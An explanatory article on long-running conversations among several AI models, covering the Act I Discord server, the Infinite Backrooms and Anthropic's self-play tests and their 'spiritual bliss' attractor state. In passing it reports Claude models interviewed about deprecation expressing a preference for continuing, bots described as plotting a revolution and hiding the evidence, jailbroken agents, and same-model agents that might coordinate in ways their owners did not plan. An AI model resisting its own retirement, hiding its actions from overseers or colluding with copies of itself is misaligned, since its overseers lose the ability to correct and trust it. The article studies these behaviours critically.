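# Long-Running Chats Among Several AI Models as a Way to Study Their Behaviour

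## What a multi-model chat environment is and how it works

A multi-model chat environment is a shared conversation in which two or more language models read and answer each other over many turns. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it; ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. Some environments contain only two copies of one model, while others include many models and people. Researchers let the conversation run, sometimes for months, and watch which personalities appear, which habits pass from one model to another, and whether the group settles on shared conventions.

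People usually get to know a language model through one-on-one chat. The user chooses the topic, the model answers as an assistant, and the user decides when to stop. Most formal tests work the same way, with a fixed list of questions in place of the user. In 2024 a developer who goes by ampdot founded Act I, a server on the group-chat service Discord where people and models talk together, and argued on the crowdfunding site Manifund that such tests give researchers a special status and create "contrived and sanitized scenarios". The argument was part of a request for donations, so it may be overstated. But while nearly everything a model responds to in a one-on-one chat comes from a person, much of what it responds to in a group comes from other models, and some of that is a response to its own earlier words. A quirk that would end as one odd reply in a private chat can come back in another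 model's message, and the next reply then builds on it.

### Base models, chat models and personas

Current language models work by continuing a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), as Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run openly available models, explains. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which produces a base model that has learned only to continue text. Given half a recipe or part of a forum argument, it will probably write more of the same. Developers then usually train it further on text laid out as messages between a user and an assistant, which produces a chat model. A chat model still continues a sequence, but the sequence now has the form of a conversation and the likely continuation is a helpful reply.

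A persona is the recognisable character a model presents through its tone, habits, stated values and typical reactions. The essay *On the functional self of LLMs* likens a base model to a simulator of everyone who wrote its training data, with no reason to identify with any one of them. Further training then draws the model towards a consistent persona, usually that of a helpful assistant. If this picture is right, a base model in a group chat has no default persona and takes one from the text so far, most of which the other participants wrote. A chat model starts with a trained persona, so an observer can look for persona drift, a gradual move away from that persona.

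A model's persona can come from its system prompt as well as its training. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model normally receives before a conversation begins. In an example from the Hugging Face guide, a single sentence in the system prompt asks for the style of a pirate. When asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model explains in thick pirate dialect that helicopters are not food. If somebody reports a striking personality in a group chat without giving the system prompt, a reader can't tell how much of the character the researcher wrote.

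The context window is the amount of text a model can read at once. The model itself keeps nothing between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's software sends the full history with each request. When a model appears to remember an earlier conversation, software has saved that information and included it in the model's context. That software is the scaffold, which controls what the model reads, when it speaks, what it remembers and which tools it has. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a harness. An agent is a model whose scaffold lets it take actions, such as opening a web page, as well as write messages.

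### How a group chat reaches a model built for two speakers

Chat models learn from two-sided conversations. Anthropic says that its models train on alternating user and assistant turns, and its interface merges consecutive messages from the same side into one. A group chat has more than two participants, so the scaffold has to convert it to this two-sided format.

Suppose a person, Mara, shares a channel with two models, Birch and Quill. Mara asks for a river that flows north. Birch suggests the Nile, Quill adds the Yenisei, and Mara asks Birch whether that is right. The scaffold now calls Quill. It collects the recent messages, converts them into one of the two forms below, and sends them to Quill with any system prompt. It then posts Quill's reply in the channel, where it becomes part of what everyone reads next.

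| In the channel | User/assistant exchange with name tags | Transcript for a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Mara asks the group | First user message: "Mara: Can anyone name a river that flows north?" | "Mara: Can anyone name a river that flows north?" |
| Birch answers | Added to the same user message: "Birch: The Nile." | "Birch: The Nile." |
| Quill adds a river | Assistant message: "The Yenisei does too." | "Quill: The Yenisei does too." |
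| Mara turns to Birch | Second user message: "Mara: Birch, is that right?" | "Mara: Birch, is that right?" |
| The scaffold requests Quill's next line | A marker that opens an assistant message | The bare name "Quill:" |

In the middle column, four lines from three participants have become three messages between two speakers. When Birch's turn comes, it gets a different version, in which "The Nile" is the assistant's message and Quill's remark about the Yenisei is on the user's side with Mara's words. Every chat model in the group receives a history in which it is the assistant and everybody else, human or not, is the user. Only the name tags show that the user is several parties, and they are just text, which the model may or may not use well.

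This probably affects the replies. Quill receives Birch's words as user messages, which chat models have learned to treat as requests, so it may try to help with a passing remark or keep acting like an obliging assistant long after the conversation has turned into banter. A smaller problem in the example is that Quill will most likely answer Mara's last question, which is meant for Birch, because the record sent to Quill ends with a user message and the start of a reply.

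The transcript treats all participants alike. The model writes the next line of a document, and it has to infer Quill's manner from the earlier lines under Quill's name and the general tone. It will probably act less like an assistant and imitate the other participants more. If the transcript didn't end with Quill's name, a base model might well write Birch's reply, since that is what comes next in such a chat. With the name there, it writes Quill's line and may then continue with Mara's and Birch's until the scaffold cuts it off.

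All of this is inference from how the models learn, but it would be easy to check by rendering the same chat both ways many times. Hugging Face does report that the wrong markers make a chat model perform drastically worse, and that without the marker that opens an assistant message, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A researcher can therefore mistake a formatting error for an odd personality.

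Anima Labs' *ChapterX*, a framework for studying models on Discord, can present a conversation to a model either as a transcript or as a two-sided exchange. Its developers call the transcript the honest representation of a conversation with many participants, and they have a point, since the two-sided version misstates who is talking to whom. The transcript can be used with chat models as well as base models. The sample configuration does this with a Claude chat model by using a prefill, which is text that the developer writes at the start of the model's reply and that the model then continues.

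This approach doesn't work with newer Claude models, because Anthropic accepts a prefill only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for later ones. A researcher who wants to add a newer Claude to an old transcript-style group therefore has to change the rendering as well as the model, and if the new model behaves differently, either change could be the cause. The scaffold could instead paste the whole transcript into a user message and ask for the next line, but that turns the chat back into a request to an assistant.

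### Whose turn it is

A model does nothing between calls, so something outside it has to start each turn. Two models usually alternate strictly. In larger groups, the scaffold can go round in a fixed order, pick the next speaker at random, call only a model that somebody has mentioned by name, or let a separate moderator program choose. The choice of rule affects the result. A fixed order gives every participant an equal share of the turns, which hides which models would have dominated. Calling models by name lets popular ones become more prominent, since each reply invites further mentions. In Act I, according to Manifund, members can respond at the same moment, choose whom to address, start conversations, and drop in and out.

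A model can "choose" silence only if the scaffold calls it anyway and gives it a way to output nothing. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for training models to make this choice, on the premise that a model that replies at every turn interrupts too much and makes a group conversation less coherent. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo-preview write 16,000 conversations, each among two to six human speakers and one AI agent, and cut them into about 217,000 examples. Each example contains up to eight messages and labels the next step as speaking or staying silent, with a single meaningless character standing for silence. In 86% of the turns where the agent speaks, nobody has addressed it by name.

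Training on these examples raised the scores of models with at least four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by 60% on average, compared with the same models without such training. The score, macro F1, weighs speaking turns and silent turns equally, so a model can't do well just by keeping quiet. But the trained models had become too quiet, and missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken. A further round of training by reward, with different weights for missed moments and needless interruptions, reduced the share of missed moments to roughly one in five.

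GPT-4-turbo-preview picked the moments that count as "right" here. The researchers had also instructed it to bring the agent in between one and three times per conversation, so the average of 1.86 interventions mostly reflects that instruction and is little evidence of how often a good participant talks. Their agent was also an assistant among people, and the study didn't test a room where most of the others are models too. Still, the result suggests that training can quite easily change how often a model talks, separately from what it has to say. An observer who calls one model shy and another domineering may be describing how talkative each was trained to be, or the scaffold's turn rule. The difference matters because a model that speaks often fills everyone's context window with its own words.

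### The other design choices

The most obvious choice is which models take part. In self-play, copies of one model talk to each other, which shows what that model does when its own style is the only input. A conversation between different models, called mixed play, can show which of them changes the other. The participants may also include base models writing as fictional characters, in which case readers can learn very little about the underlying model from its name in the channel.

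Human participants make the chat livelier but harder to interpret. They restart stalled conversations and give attention to what amuses them, so a model's habit may persist because of them. Assigning the models a task gives the researcher something to score, but it also encourages them to be businesslike, which may suppress the habits the researcher hoped to see.

Scaffolds handle memory in different ways. The simplest pass on only the most recent messages; the sample configuration of Anima Labs keeps 400. Act I carried no history between channels, so the software could not spread a habit from one channel to another, although people still could. Other scaffolds let an agent write a memory file that it receives again in later sessions. Memory can also serve as an experimental control. In ChapterX, a researcher can open a thread from an earlier message and let the conversation develop differently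 from there, which is similar to repeating an experiment, though only roughly.

The last choice is how long a run lasts, a run being one complete execution of an environment from its starting state. Several patterns that interest researchers take time to appear. One is an attractor state, a style, topic or loop that a model's conversations repeatedly settle into from different starting points. Another is behavioural spread, in which one participant's habit appears in others in the same conversation. A third is a convention, a shared way of doing something that a group settles on without being told to. The drawback of a long run is that even several months of conversation count as only one run. To find out whether the group made a difference, the researcher also needs a solo control, in which the same model faces the same situation without the other models.

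Seven environments from 2024 to 2026 show how much these settings can vary. Act I is ampdot's server. AI Village keeps agents in one group chat for months and uses memory files to maintain continuity between sessions. Emergence World consists of five simulated towns run by different models, and Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Two more are plain conversations, one in self-play and one in mixed play. In the naming games, a population of models has to agree on a name for something. The table outlines the usual arrangement of each environment.

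| Case | Who takes part | What sets the turns | May people write? | Task | What carries over | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act I | People, chat models, base-model characters | Members respond when they choose | Yes | None | History of the same channel | Open-ended |
| Self-play | Copies of one model | Strict alternation | No | None or very little | The conversation so far | One bounded conversation |
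| Mixed play | Different models | Strict alternation | No | Little or none | The conversation so far | One bounded conversation |
| AI Village | Agents on different models | Agents post as they work | At times | Goals from the organisers | Memory files | Months |
| Emergence World | Agents in five towns | Simulation software | No | Life in a town | Stored memories | Days |
| Naming games | A population of models | A program pairs the players | No | Match the partner's choice | Recent rounds | Many short rounds |
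| Moltbook | Agents of many owners | Each agent's own scaffold | Officially, only read | None from the site | Whatever each owner's scaffold stores | Open-ended |

Hardly any two rows match in more than a few columns, so it is risky to attribute a difference between two cases to the models in them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, a survey of research on how agents act, that complex behaviour such as negotiation or deception rarely arises from a model alone. They say it arises when a model is part of a system with memory, planning and tools, and that it then depends on the history of the interaction and on the other participants. They offer this as a reason to study agents by observation and experiment as well as by examining their internals. But if the setting produces much of the behaviour, a habit that a model shows in one group chat may be specific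 to that chat.

### Where the method came from

In May 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*. People sometimes compare interpretability, the study of a model's internals, to neuroscience. Shlegeris pointed out that psychologists also study the human mind, mostly through behaviour, and he wanted more people to do the equivalent for language models. He advised spending a lot of time with the models, writing with their help and learning their quirks. He also suggested small experiments, such as comparing how models of different sizes complete "Grass is green, egg yolk is", altering a passage to see how the predictions change, or looking for natural-looking text that makes a model do something very strange.

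Shlegeris was then working mainly with GPT-2 small, which was tiny even by the standards of the day. He thought that someone who knew how it tended to behave could tell interpretability researchers which behaviours were worth explaining. Such a person might also find inputs that lead a model to behave badly, so that developers could train against them. He added that he would not rely on this to solve the whole problem of deceptive models. The post describes one person investigating one model and includes no group chats, though Shlegeris guessed that very capable future systems might communicate with each other at least partly in natural language, which people could then read.

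A year later Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put twenty-five agents into a simulated town called Smallville. All of them ran on ChatGPT, and each began with a one-paragraph description of its occupation and its relationships with the others. The scaffold recorded everything an agent experienced as plain sentences in a log called the memory stream. Before each step it retrieved the entries that scored highest on relevance, recency and importance. From time to time it had the model draw broader conclusions from those memories, and it used the conclusions to plan the agent's day. It added the conclusions and plans to the stream, where they shaped later behaviour.

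The researchers gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party. Over two days of game time, the agents passed on invitations, one asked another to come as a date, and several turned up together on time. In separate interviews with single agents, removing memory, reflection or planning made the answers less believable. The most common failures were failing to retrieve relevant memories, inventing embellishments, and a stiff politeness that came from the underlying model. Park and colleagues also warned that describing agents as going places and doing things is shorthand and doesn't imply human-like agency. The same caution applies to saying that models "join" a chat or "refuse" a request.

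Smallville showed that a scaffold with memory could keep a group of agents coherent for longer than one exchange. But it was designed to imitate people believably, and because every resident ran on the same model, it could not show how models differ. Act I took up that question the following year. Its funding page cites Shlegeris's post as its reference, and the server applied his advice to spend a lot of time with the models, using a chat where several of them talked at once.

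## Act I: people and models in one Discord server

Act I grew out of a single AI character. ampdot wanted the character to be pro-social and, according to a comment on Manifund, thought it should have friends and grow up among other AIs instead of in a sterile environment. By September 2024, roughly 20 to 30 people were taking part, and the server had reached Discord's limit of fifty bots, so ampdot had begun removing inactive ones. The most active person was Janus, the pseudonymous writer of *Simulators*, an influential essay on what language models are. For several weeks, Janus had talked to models mainly through Act I.

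The stated aim was to treat researchers and AI agents as "coequal members". Within a conversation they were more or less equal, since a bot could start a topic or address anybody. But people decided which bots existed, which model each one ran on and what its prompt said, and they changed these things often. ampdot expected the bots to start modifying themselves soon, which would have made the members more equal and the results much harder to interpret.

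Most of the bots ran on Chapter II, software that lets a developer set up a new character and try it out very quickly. Its precursor came from a small commercial lab that ampdot used to lead. Independent developers supplied other bots, such as Ruri and Aoi from a project called Polyverse. The names in the channel were a poor guide to the models behind them. This is how ampdot described the main ones:

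| Name in the channel | Model behind it |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's chat models of those names |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google's chat model |
| I-405 | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, Meta's chat model |
| H-405 | Hermes 3 405B, a chat model that Nous Research built on Llama |
| Keltham, January | Claude 3 Opus, playing a character |
| François Arago and the other characters | Llama 3.1 405B in its base version |

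Keltham is the hero of a long piece of web fiction, and Arago was a nineteenth-century French scientist. The main text of the funding page lists Keltham as a base-model character, but ampdot wrote in a later comment that Keltham ran on Claude 3 Opus "at time of writing". Either the model changed or one of the descriptions is imprecise. Either way, an anecdote about Keltham means little without a date.

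On a typical day, three or four people were active for several hours, in several discussions at once. According to ampdot, there were no unattended loops between AIs, unlike in the Infinite Backrooms, where copies of Claude 3 Opus talked to each other without supervision. Even so, the models' output cost about $1,500 a month. Because people were always there to revive some threads and let others lapse, Act I can't show how models behave when left to themselves.

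### The claimed findings

ampdot's list of results mixes patterns, which supposedly showed up over weeks, with single episodes. The patterns get about a line each, with no counts and no transcripts. Most of the episodes come with links to examples, though ampdot concedes that these offer only a "slice of life" and don't capture the longer trends.

Refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were "infecting other agents", including base models. This is unsurprising for a base model, because a refusal is a likely next line in a transcript where another speaker has just declined twice to go on. The effect should fade once Sonnet's messages drop out of the context window. Imitation may explain less of the chat models' behaviour, since they have been trained to respond in their own way. But a conversation that makes Sonnet refuse has probably reached a subject that other chat models would refuse even if Sonnet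 were absent.

This would have been fairly easy to test. Someone could have deleted Sonnet's refusals from the conversation and let the other models answer again a few dozen times. Since Act I carried no history between channels, someone could also have made a rougher comparison without rerunning anything, by checking whether the same agents refused more in channels where Sonnet was talking. ampdot published neither. Even if it is all imitation, the observation has some practical value. A company that puts a cautious model and a permissive one in the same channel would want to know that the permissive one may start refusing. It would also want to know how often, which one line on a funding page can't establish.

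The same refusals supposedly had the opposite effect on agents that ampdot calls "jailbroken", meaning that somebody had steered them past their trained limits. These agents are said to have become more robust to refusals by observing Sonnet's and reflecting on them. This and the claim about infection can both be true if being jailbroken determines whether an agent refuses more or less after seeing Sonnet refuse. But people are likely to call an agent jailbroken precisely because it carries on while others refuse, in which case the label only restates the outcome.

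Imitation could also explain this without reflection, since an agent with a hundred uninhibited replies in its context window has a hundred examples to continue from. If people in the channel were also teasing Sonnet about its refusals, which seems likely given who was there, the agents would have seen refusing treated as Sonnet's habit alone. To test whether reflection mattered, a researcher could remove the passages in which the agents comment on the refusals, keep everything else, and see whether the agents still resist copying Sonnet.

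ampdot also reports that agents adopted each other's personalities, and gives Gemini "picking up behaviors of base models" as an example. It is a pity that the page doesn't name the behaviours, because this may be the most informative case of spread on the list. The base models were always going to take their personas from the chat, but if Gemini started to write like its base-model neighbours, that would be persona drift.

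The obvious alternative explanation is again that Gemini imitates whatever is in its context window. The format may also matter, and ampdot doesn't state whether Gemini received a plain transcript or a two-sided exchange. A fair test would keep the format but replace the base models' lines with lines from another model, such as Claude. If Gemini still loosens up, the base models had little effect.

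### The Claude Opus agents that wrote as one

According to ampdot, agents that ran on the same underlying model, "especially Claude Opus", identified with each other as a single collective agent with shared consciousness and intention. They did so even though they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them they were the same model. A more cautious description is that these agents wrote messages in which they described themselves as one being. Based on ampdot's comment about which model each bot ran on, the group may have been as small as three: Claude 3 Opus itself, Keltham and January.

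There are several simpler explanations for these messages than the agents recognising each other from their writing alone. If they did recognise each other that way, the result would be important, because copies of one model that can identify each other under different names could also coordinate in ways their owners didn't plan.

The agents may have read it in the channel. "Not being told" presumably refers to their prompts, but the bots shared the channel with the people who built them, who liked to talk about how models behave. A single remark that January was running on Opus would have been enough while it stayed in the context window.

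They may also have been playing along. Two agents running on the same model tend to write alike, and when one writes "we are the same", it is easy for the other to agree. The theme also suited the group. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Janus had "experimented extensively with coaxing Claude into eschatological territory", meaning talk of the end of the world and what lies beyond it. Separate minds that turn out to be one fit well into that kind of story. Claude 3 Opus might have told the same story to a bot running on Llama, a different model.

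Most of the characters in Act I ran on the same base version of Llama. If sharing a model were enough to produce a collective identity, these characters should have formed the largest collective on the server, but ampdot singles out Opus. This suggests that the effect depended more on the persona Anthropic trained into Claude 3 Opus than on identical models detecting each other, although a base model also has less of a stable self to recognise.

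Another of ampdot's episodes suggests a better test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to moderate a debate between Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and "a base model simulation of Claude Opus". So, at least for a while, the server contained an imitation of Opus as well as Keltham, which was Opus (if the comment is right) but was supposed to sound like someone else. If the Opus agents welcomed the imitation into the collective, they were responding to style. If they left it out and included Keltham, style alone wouldn't explain their choice. ampdot doesn't report which happened, or whether anyone checked.

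Janus later returned to the question of what a model identifies with. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) considers three candidates: a single step of computation, one continuous conversation, and the weights, which are the trained numbers that every copy of a model shares. It settles mainly on the weights because, it argues, a model reasoning about its own continuation attaches its name to them. If that is correct, two Opus agents are being consistent when they call themselves one. But a model can also pick up this idea from the many explanations of language models in its training text, and repeat it to another agent without having recognised anything.

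### The agent that called for help

The best-documented claim is about an episode with two linked examples. Llama 3.1 405B Instruct sometimes broke down into strings of apparently random tokens. Once, when this happened, Arago, the base-model character, invoked Opus to bring Llama back to coherence, and Llama recovered. ampdot takes this to show that different kinds of agents can cooperate to make each other more coherent.

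The same list includes a second episode, in which Llama 3.1 405B Instruct "snaps back into coherence" autonomously. If it sometimes recovers without help, a recovery after a message from Opus may be a coincidence, and two examples are too few to tell. It seems plausible that Opus helped, since junk in the context window makes more junk likely and several paragraphs of clear prose make it less likely. But a page pasted in from an encyclopaedia might have worked just as well. A researcher would need to compare the rates of recovery after a message from Opus, after unrelated text of the same length, and with no added text.

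Arago's part in it was also less deliberate than it sounds. Arago ran on a base model, and when one member of a group chat starts to babble, the likely next line could easily be a request for another member to step in. The scaffold then turned that line into an actual call for a reply. The outcome was still useful, and since no single model produced it, it is a fair example of something that can't happen in a one-on-one chat.

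ampdot adds that the junk may have had hidden content, since other language models seemed able to interpret it. That should be treated with suspicion until someone has shown the same junk to two models separately and compared their readings. Language models will interpret nearly anything if the conversation invites it, and agreement between two models in the same channel proves nothing when one of them has read the other's answer.

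The people picked up habits too. Members had been using a tag meaning "out of context" to steer Claude out of whatever scene it was in. ampdot and Janus came to use the tag on each other to step out of a personal dispute, apparently with success. This is a small example of a habit spreading from how people handled models to how they handled each other.

### The case for a natural setting

ampdot's defence of the whole arrangement starts from a prediction. Future AI systems will belong to many different owners and will deal with each other and with people, sometimes with no operator present. Researchers should therefore watch them under roughly those conditions before they become common, over the same channels that people already use to talk.

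Chats like those in Act I are a good way to find new questions, because a fixed test can only cover what its author thought to ask. It's unlikely that anyone in 2024 had an evaluation for whether two characters running on the same model would declare themselves a single being. Once somebody has seen this happen, even once in messy conditions, others can design a proper test for it. Anima Labs, which Janus and Antra Tessera founded in 2025, similarly holds that isolated evaluations "miss most of what's interesting". One donor who had taken part in Act I wrote that people learned a lot on the server about the models' personalities that doesn't come through in ordinary chats.

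The server is less convincing as a preview of the future. It was invite-only, and two moderators had to approve each newcomer. Some members were there because they were good at getting models to do unusual things. ampdot described its priority as discovering emergent behaviour "through high levels of antifragile chaos", which a bank connecting its agents to a supplier's would probably not share. The setting was natural for this community, but how much of what happened there would happen elsewhere is an open question. ampdot saw part of the problem, and listed among the ways the project could fail that the behaviours might not carry over to the next generation of models, or that developers might train them out.

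Because turn-taking was free, several members could be generating replies at once, so the order of messages doesn't reliably show who had read what. When one refusal appears just below another, the second model may have been imitating the first, or it may have started its reply before the first one was posted. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what each model received, which a screenshot doesn't contain.

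### The missing write-ups

Ivan Vendrov gave money to Act I, called it one of the most interesting lines of research, and said he didn't expect existing institutions to do it well. In the same comment he complained that the state of the research was hard to follow and asked for more write-ups of the quality of *Simulators*. ampdot replied that patterns would become clearer to members as the project went on, and hoped to pay one person's living expenses for a month to help distil those patterns.

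The complaint was fair, and ampdot had already named the main risks as failing to pass on insights and failing to get curated conversations into the training data of future models. Part of the obstacle was evidently a lack of money and time. ampdot expected the server to produce between 15 and 45 gigabytes of logs a day and was asking for funds to archive and index them, and to rent the hardware needed to look inside the models. Confidentiality wasn't the obstacle, since ampdot told another donor who asked about it that the only access with such a restriction was to a base version of GPT-4, which Act I wasn't using.

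The public mostly saw Act I through posts on Twitter. ampdot cited two of them as examples of how Act I educated people. One, with 240,000 views, announced "the birth of AIs evolving their own culture". The other, with 120,000, described how AIs on a Discord server had plotted a revolution, got cold feet and tried to hide the evidence. Both posts got more views than any of the findings. Several of the bots were playing fictional characters, and a plot among them is also what one would expect from role-play. Readers can't judge who started it from a post that leaves out the preceding conversation.

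Posts like these over-represent whatever is entertaining, and the audience noticed. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* collected answers from users of X (formerly Twitter) to the question of what Janus was doing with Claude. One found the work thought-provoking and helpful for exploring what models can do, "but fundamentally it's entertainment". Another called it engagement farming. The paper describes the work as hard to classify. Austin Chen of Manifund had similar trouble deciding whether Act I belonged in a funding round for community projects. He took it out, then put it back after realising that much of it was people talking to each other and to AIs, and that little of it resembled a research study.

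About two years after the fundraiser, another commenter was still asking what had emerged and offering to help with write-ups. ampdot doesn't seem to have published a longer account of the findings since.

### What came after

It is unclear whether the original server still runs in 2026. ampdot had planned further instances with different rules for joining and different goals, but there is little sign of what became of them. The approach has continued at Anima Labs, a San Francisco research institute that Tessera and Janus were running by 2025. Tessera had commented on the funding page in 2024, asking to get involved.

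Its Discord software, ChapterX, appears from its name to be a descendant of Chapter II, and it fixes some of the weaknesses that make the old findings hard to assess. ChapterX keeps no conversation memory of its own and fetches the history afresh each time. For every reply, it logs the Discord messages, the request sent to the model, and the model's response. A researcher can look up any message by its address and read the exact input the model received. With such records, a researcher could check whether Gemini's input included the base models' lines, or whether January's included someone's mention of Opus.

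In mid-2026, *Connectome Ecosystem*, Anima Labs' overview of its software, listed ChapterX as stable and a second program, Arc, as still in active development. Arc runs group chats in a more controlled environment and can generate many alternative replies from the same point, so that a researcher can see whether a striking answer is typical or a fluke. A third program, Connectome, is for agents that run for much longer than one task. Anima Labs' *Connectome* page describes them as speaking "as participants rather than 'assistants'", which was also Act I's aim. The institute admits that Connectome has many variables and a lot of hidden state, and recommends ChapterX for experiments.

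The overview also claims that exposure to other models affects how a persona develops in a conversation "in highly informative ways". This is the central claim of Act I, and the overview still gives no data for it. Neither of the institute's two named research programmes addresses it. *Still Alive* is an archive of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their own deprecation (withdrawal from public use). Anima Labs reports that all current Claude models expressed a preference for continuing, and that this held across interviewers with radically different dispositions. The other programme, *Latent Affect*, examines how four openly available models represent emotion and desire internally. So the people who argued most strongly against isolated tests have done their most systematic work with interviews and measurements. Act I would have been far more useful if it had done the equivalent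 of *Still Alive*, which published its transcripts and varied the interviewer.

*On Deprecations*, the institute's position paper, argues for keeping old models available. Tessera and Janus maintain that a released model becomes part of relationships and communities, and that storing its weights doesn't preserve these. They also mention the loss of research value, which Act I illustrates well. Its most remarkable claim is about Claude 3 Opus. When Anthropic announced that it would deprecate access to that model through its developer interface, Tessera noted on the forum LessWrong that subscribers to the Claude website would keep access, and that researchers could apply to a special programme with an outline of their project. The website's chat window can't be used to run Keltham and January in a Discord channel, so anyone who wanted to repeat the observation would have to apply to the programme.

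## Copies of one model left to talk to each other

In March 2024, a few months before Act I, the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey connected two instances of Claude 3 Opus and had a program pass each reply to the other side. In Act I, people were always around to revive a thread or change the subject, but no person wrote anything in Ayrey's conversations once they had started. He published the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms.

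Ayrey did write the beginning, though, and it was far from neutral. One instance had a system prompt that cast it as a computer's command line and made capital letters, punctuation and meaning optional. The other received a message explaining that it was about to talk to another AI of its own type and could type a certain key sequence to stop. In the early turns, one instance usually types commands as if browsing an unfamiliar computer, and the other invents the files that those commands open. Before long the files contain prophecies, parody scripture, pictures made of keyboard characters, and speculation about whether the two instances are conscious. One conversation produced a mock religion based on an obscene picture from the early internet.

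Ayrey then trained a Llama model on material from these experiments and let it post on X as Truth Terminal. It promoted the mock religion there and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. In October 2024 an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency named after the joke, and the bot's posts helped push the coin's market value into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

A model told that meaning is optional will probably produce something strange, so the Backrooms are weak evidence of what Claude does without such a prompt. Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, had assumed that conversations like these needed a lot of steering. In *Claude Finds God*, an Asterisk interview with him and a colleague, he says he had to revise that view considerably when he ran the experiment with generic prompts.

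### Anthropic's self-play tests

Anthropic published the results in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that reports the company's tests of the model. It connected two instances and gave them little more than a sentence such as "You have complete freedom." It then counted the words and emojis in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

The conversations began with greetings and, in 90 to 100% of cases, quickly moved to consciousness and what it might be like to be an AI. The two instances then thanked and praised each other at length. By turn 30, most conversations had reached cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, rows of emojis, or near-empty messages that stood for silence. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The company reports that it did not train the model to do this, and cites earlier sightings on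 X, including two posts by Janus.

All 200 transcripts contained the word "consciousness", on average about 96 times each. Emoji use varied more. The praying hands appeared in 42.5% of transcripts and the spiral in only 16.5%, with one conversation containing 2,725 spirals, about nine tenths of the experiment's total. Retellings tend to make the results sound more uniform than they were. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post that compares explanations, says about 100% of conversations progress into bliss. But Anthropic's figure of 90 to 100% is for talk about consciousness, and Anthropic says only that "most" conversations reached the mystical phase.

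When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before any chanting or silence. These best-known parts of the finding therefore depended on a scaffold that kept prompting the instances for messages after they would have stopped.

Anthropic also found the pattern in conversations that had a task. In its automated audits, another model gives Claude a role or an assignment, sometimes a harmful one, and tries to provoke bad behaviour. About 13% of these interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one of them, Claude starts by planning a criminal network, with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, and ends with Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate. The audits' fixed number of turns helps explain this. An auditor that had finished its assignment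 would go on chatting, which left the two models in much the same position as the pair with no assignment.

Conversations with people rarely went this way. Anthropic screened 250,000 transcripts from early testing with real users for expressions of extreme happiness and found 1,787. Of those, 3.87% were grouped as recursive philosophical exploration of consciousness, which is about 69 conversations, or roughly one in 3,600 of the transcripts screened. The screen could have missed calmer versions, but someone who had read only user chats would have had little reason to expect what two copies do together.

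### Newer Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) repeated the experiment across several generations of models, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Each conversation opened with some version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common topic | How conversations ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | No figure given |
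| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss in 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | No figure given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No figure given | Exchanges of single emojis in 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emojis in 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish in 55% |

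The bliss state disappears from the 4.5 generation onward. Emoji use also fell, from an average of 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview. Something in Anthropic's training evidently changed where the conversations end up, though the company doesn't say what it was or whether it intended the change.

The change in topics is probably smaller than it looks from the figures. Consciousness is the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, compared with 72% for Sonnet 4. But Mythos Preview's main topic, "uncertainty", is uncertainty about its own experience. A typical conversation opens with one instance asking the other what its experience is like right now and requesting an unrehearsed answer, which a reader could easily classify as a conversation about consciousness. The difference in endings is harder to attribute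 to labelling, since a page of infinity symbols doesn't look much like two models exchanging polite goodbyes without managing to stop.

Another of Anthropic's tests is close to a control with only one model. A user sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over. For about seven turns the model remarked on the repetition. It then invented something it could continue, such as a serial story about a village of animals, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emojis or a "hi". So, at least for this model, a long conversation can dwindle to emojis without a second model. The second model probably determines what the conversation is about, because two instances that can only react to each other tend to talk about each other.

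Anthropic describes these habits as distinct "personalities" but is unsure whether they deserve the name or are only trained stylistic tendencies. It also noticed that none of the models kept a project going. Some pairs invented a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 nor its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists a section on self-play in its contents. Self-play results for these models would have shown whether the endings still change with each generation.

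### Attractor states in models from other developers

*Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a blog post about a weekend spent connecting two Claudes, refers readers to a more rigorous catalogue by aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan. They compiled it in February 2026 at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They gave both copies of each model the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", started each conversation with one of five open prompts, two of which Anthropic had also used, and stopped it after 30 turns. They ran only five conversations per model, compared with Anthropic's 200, but they covered models from many developers.

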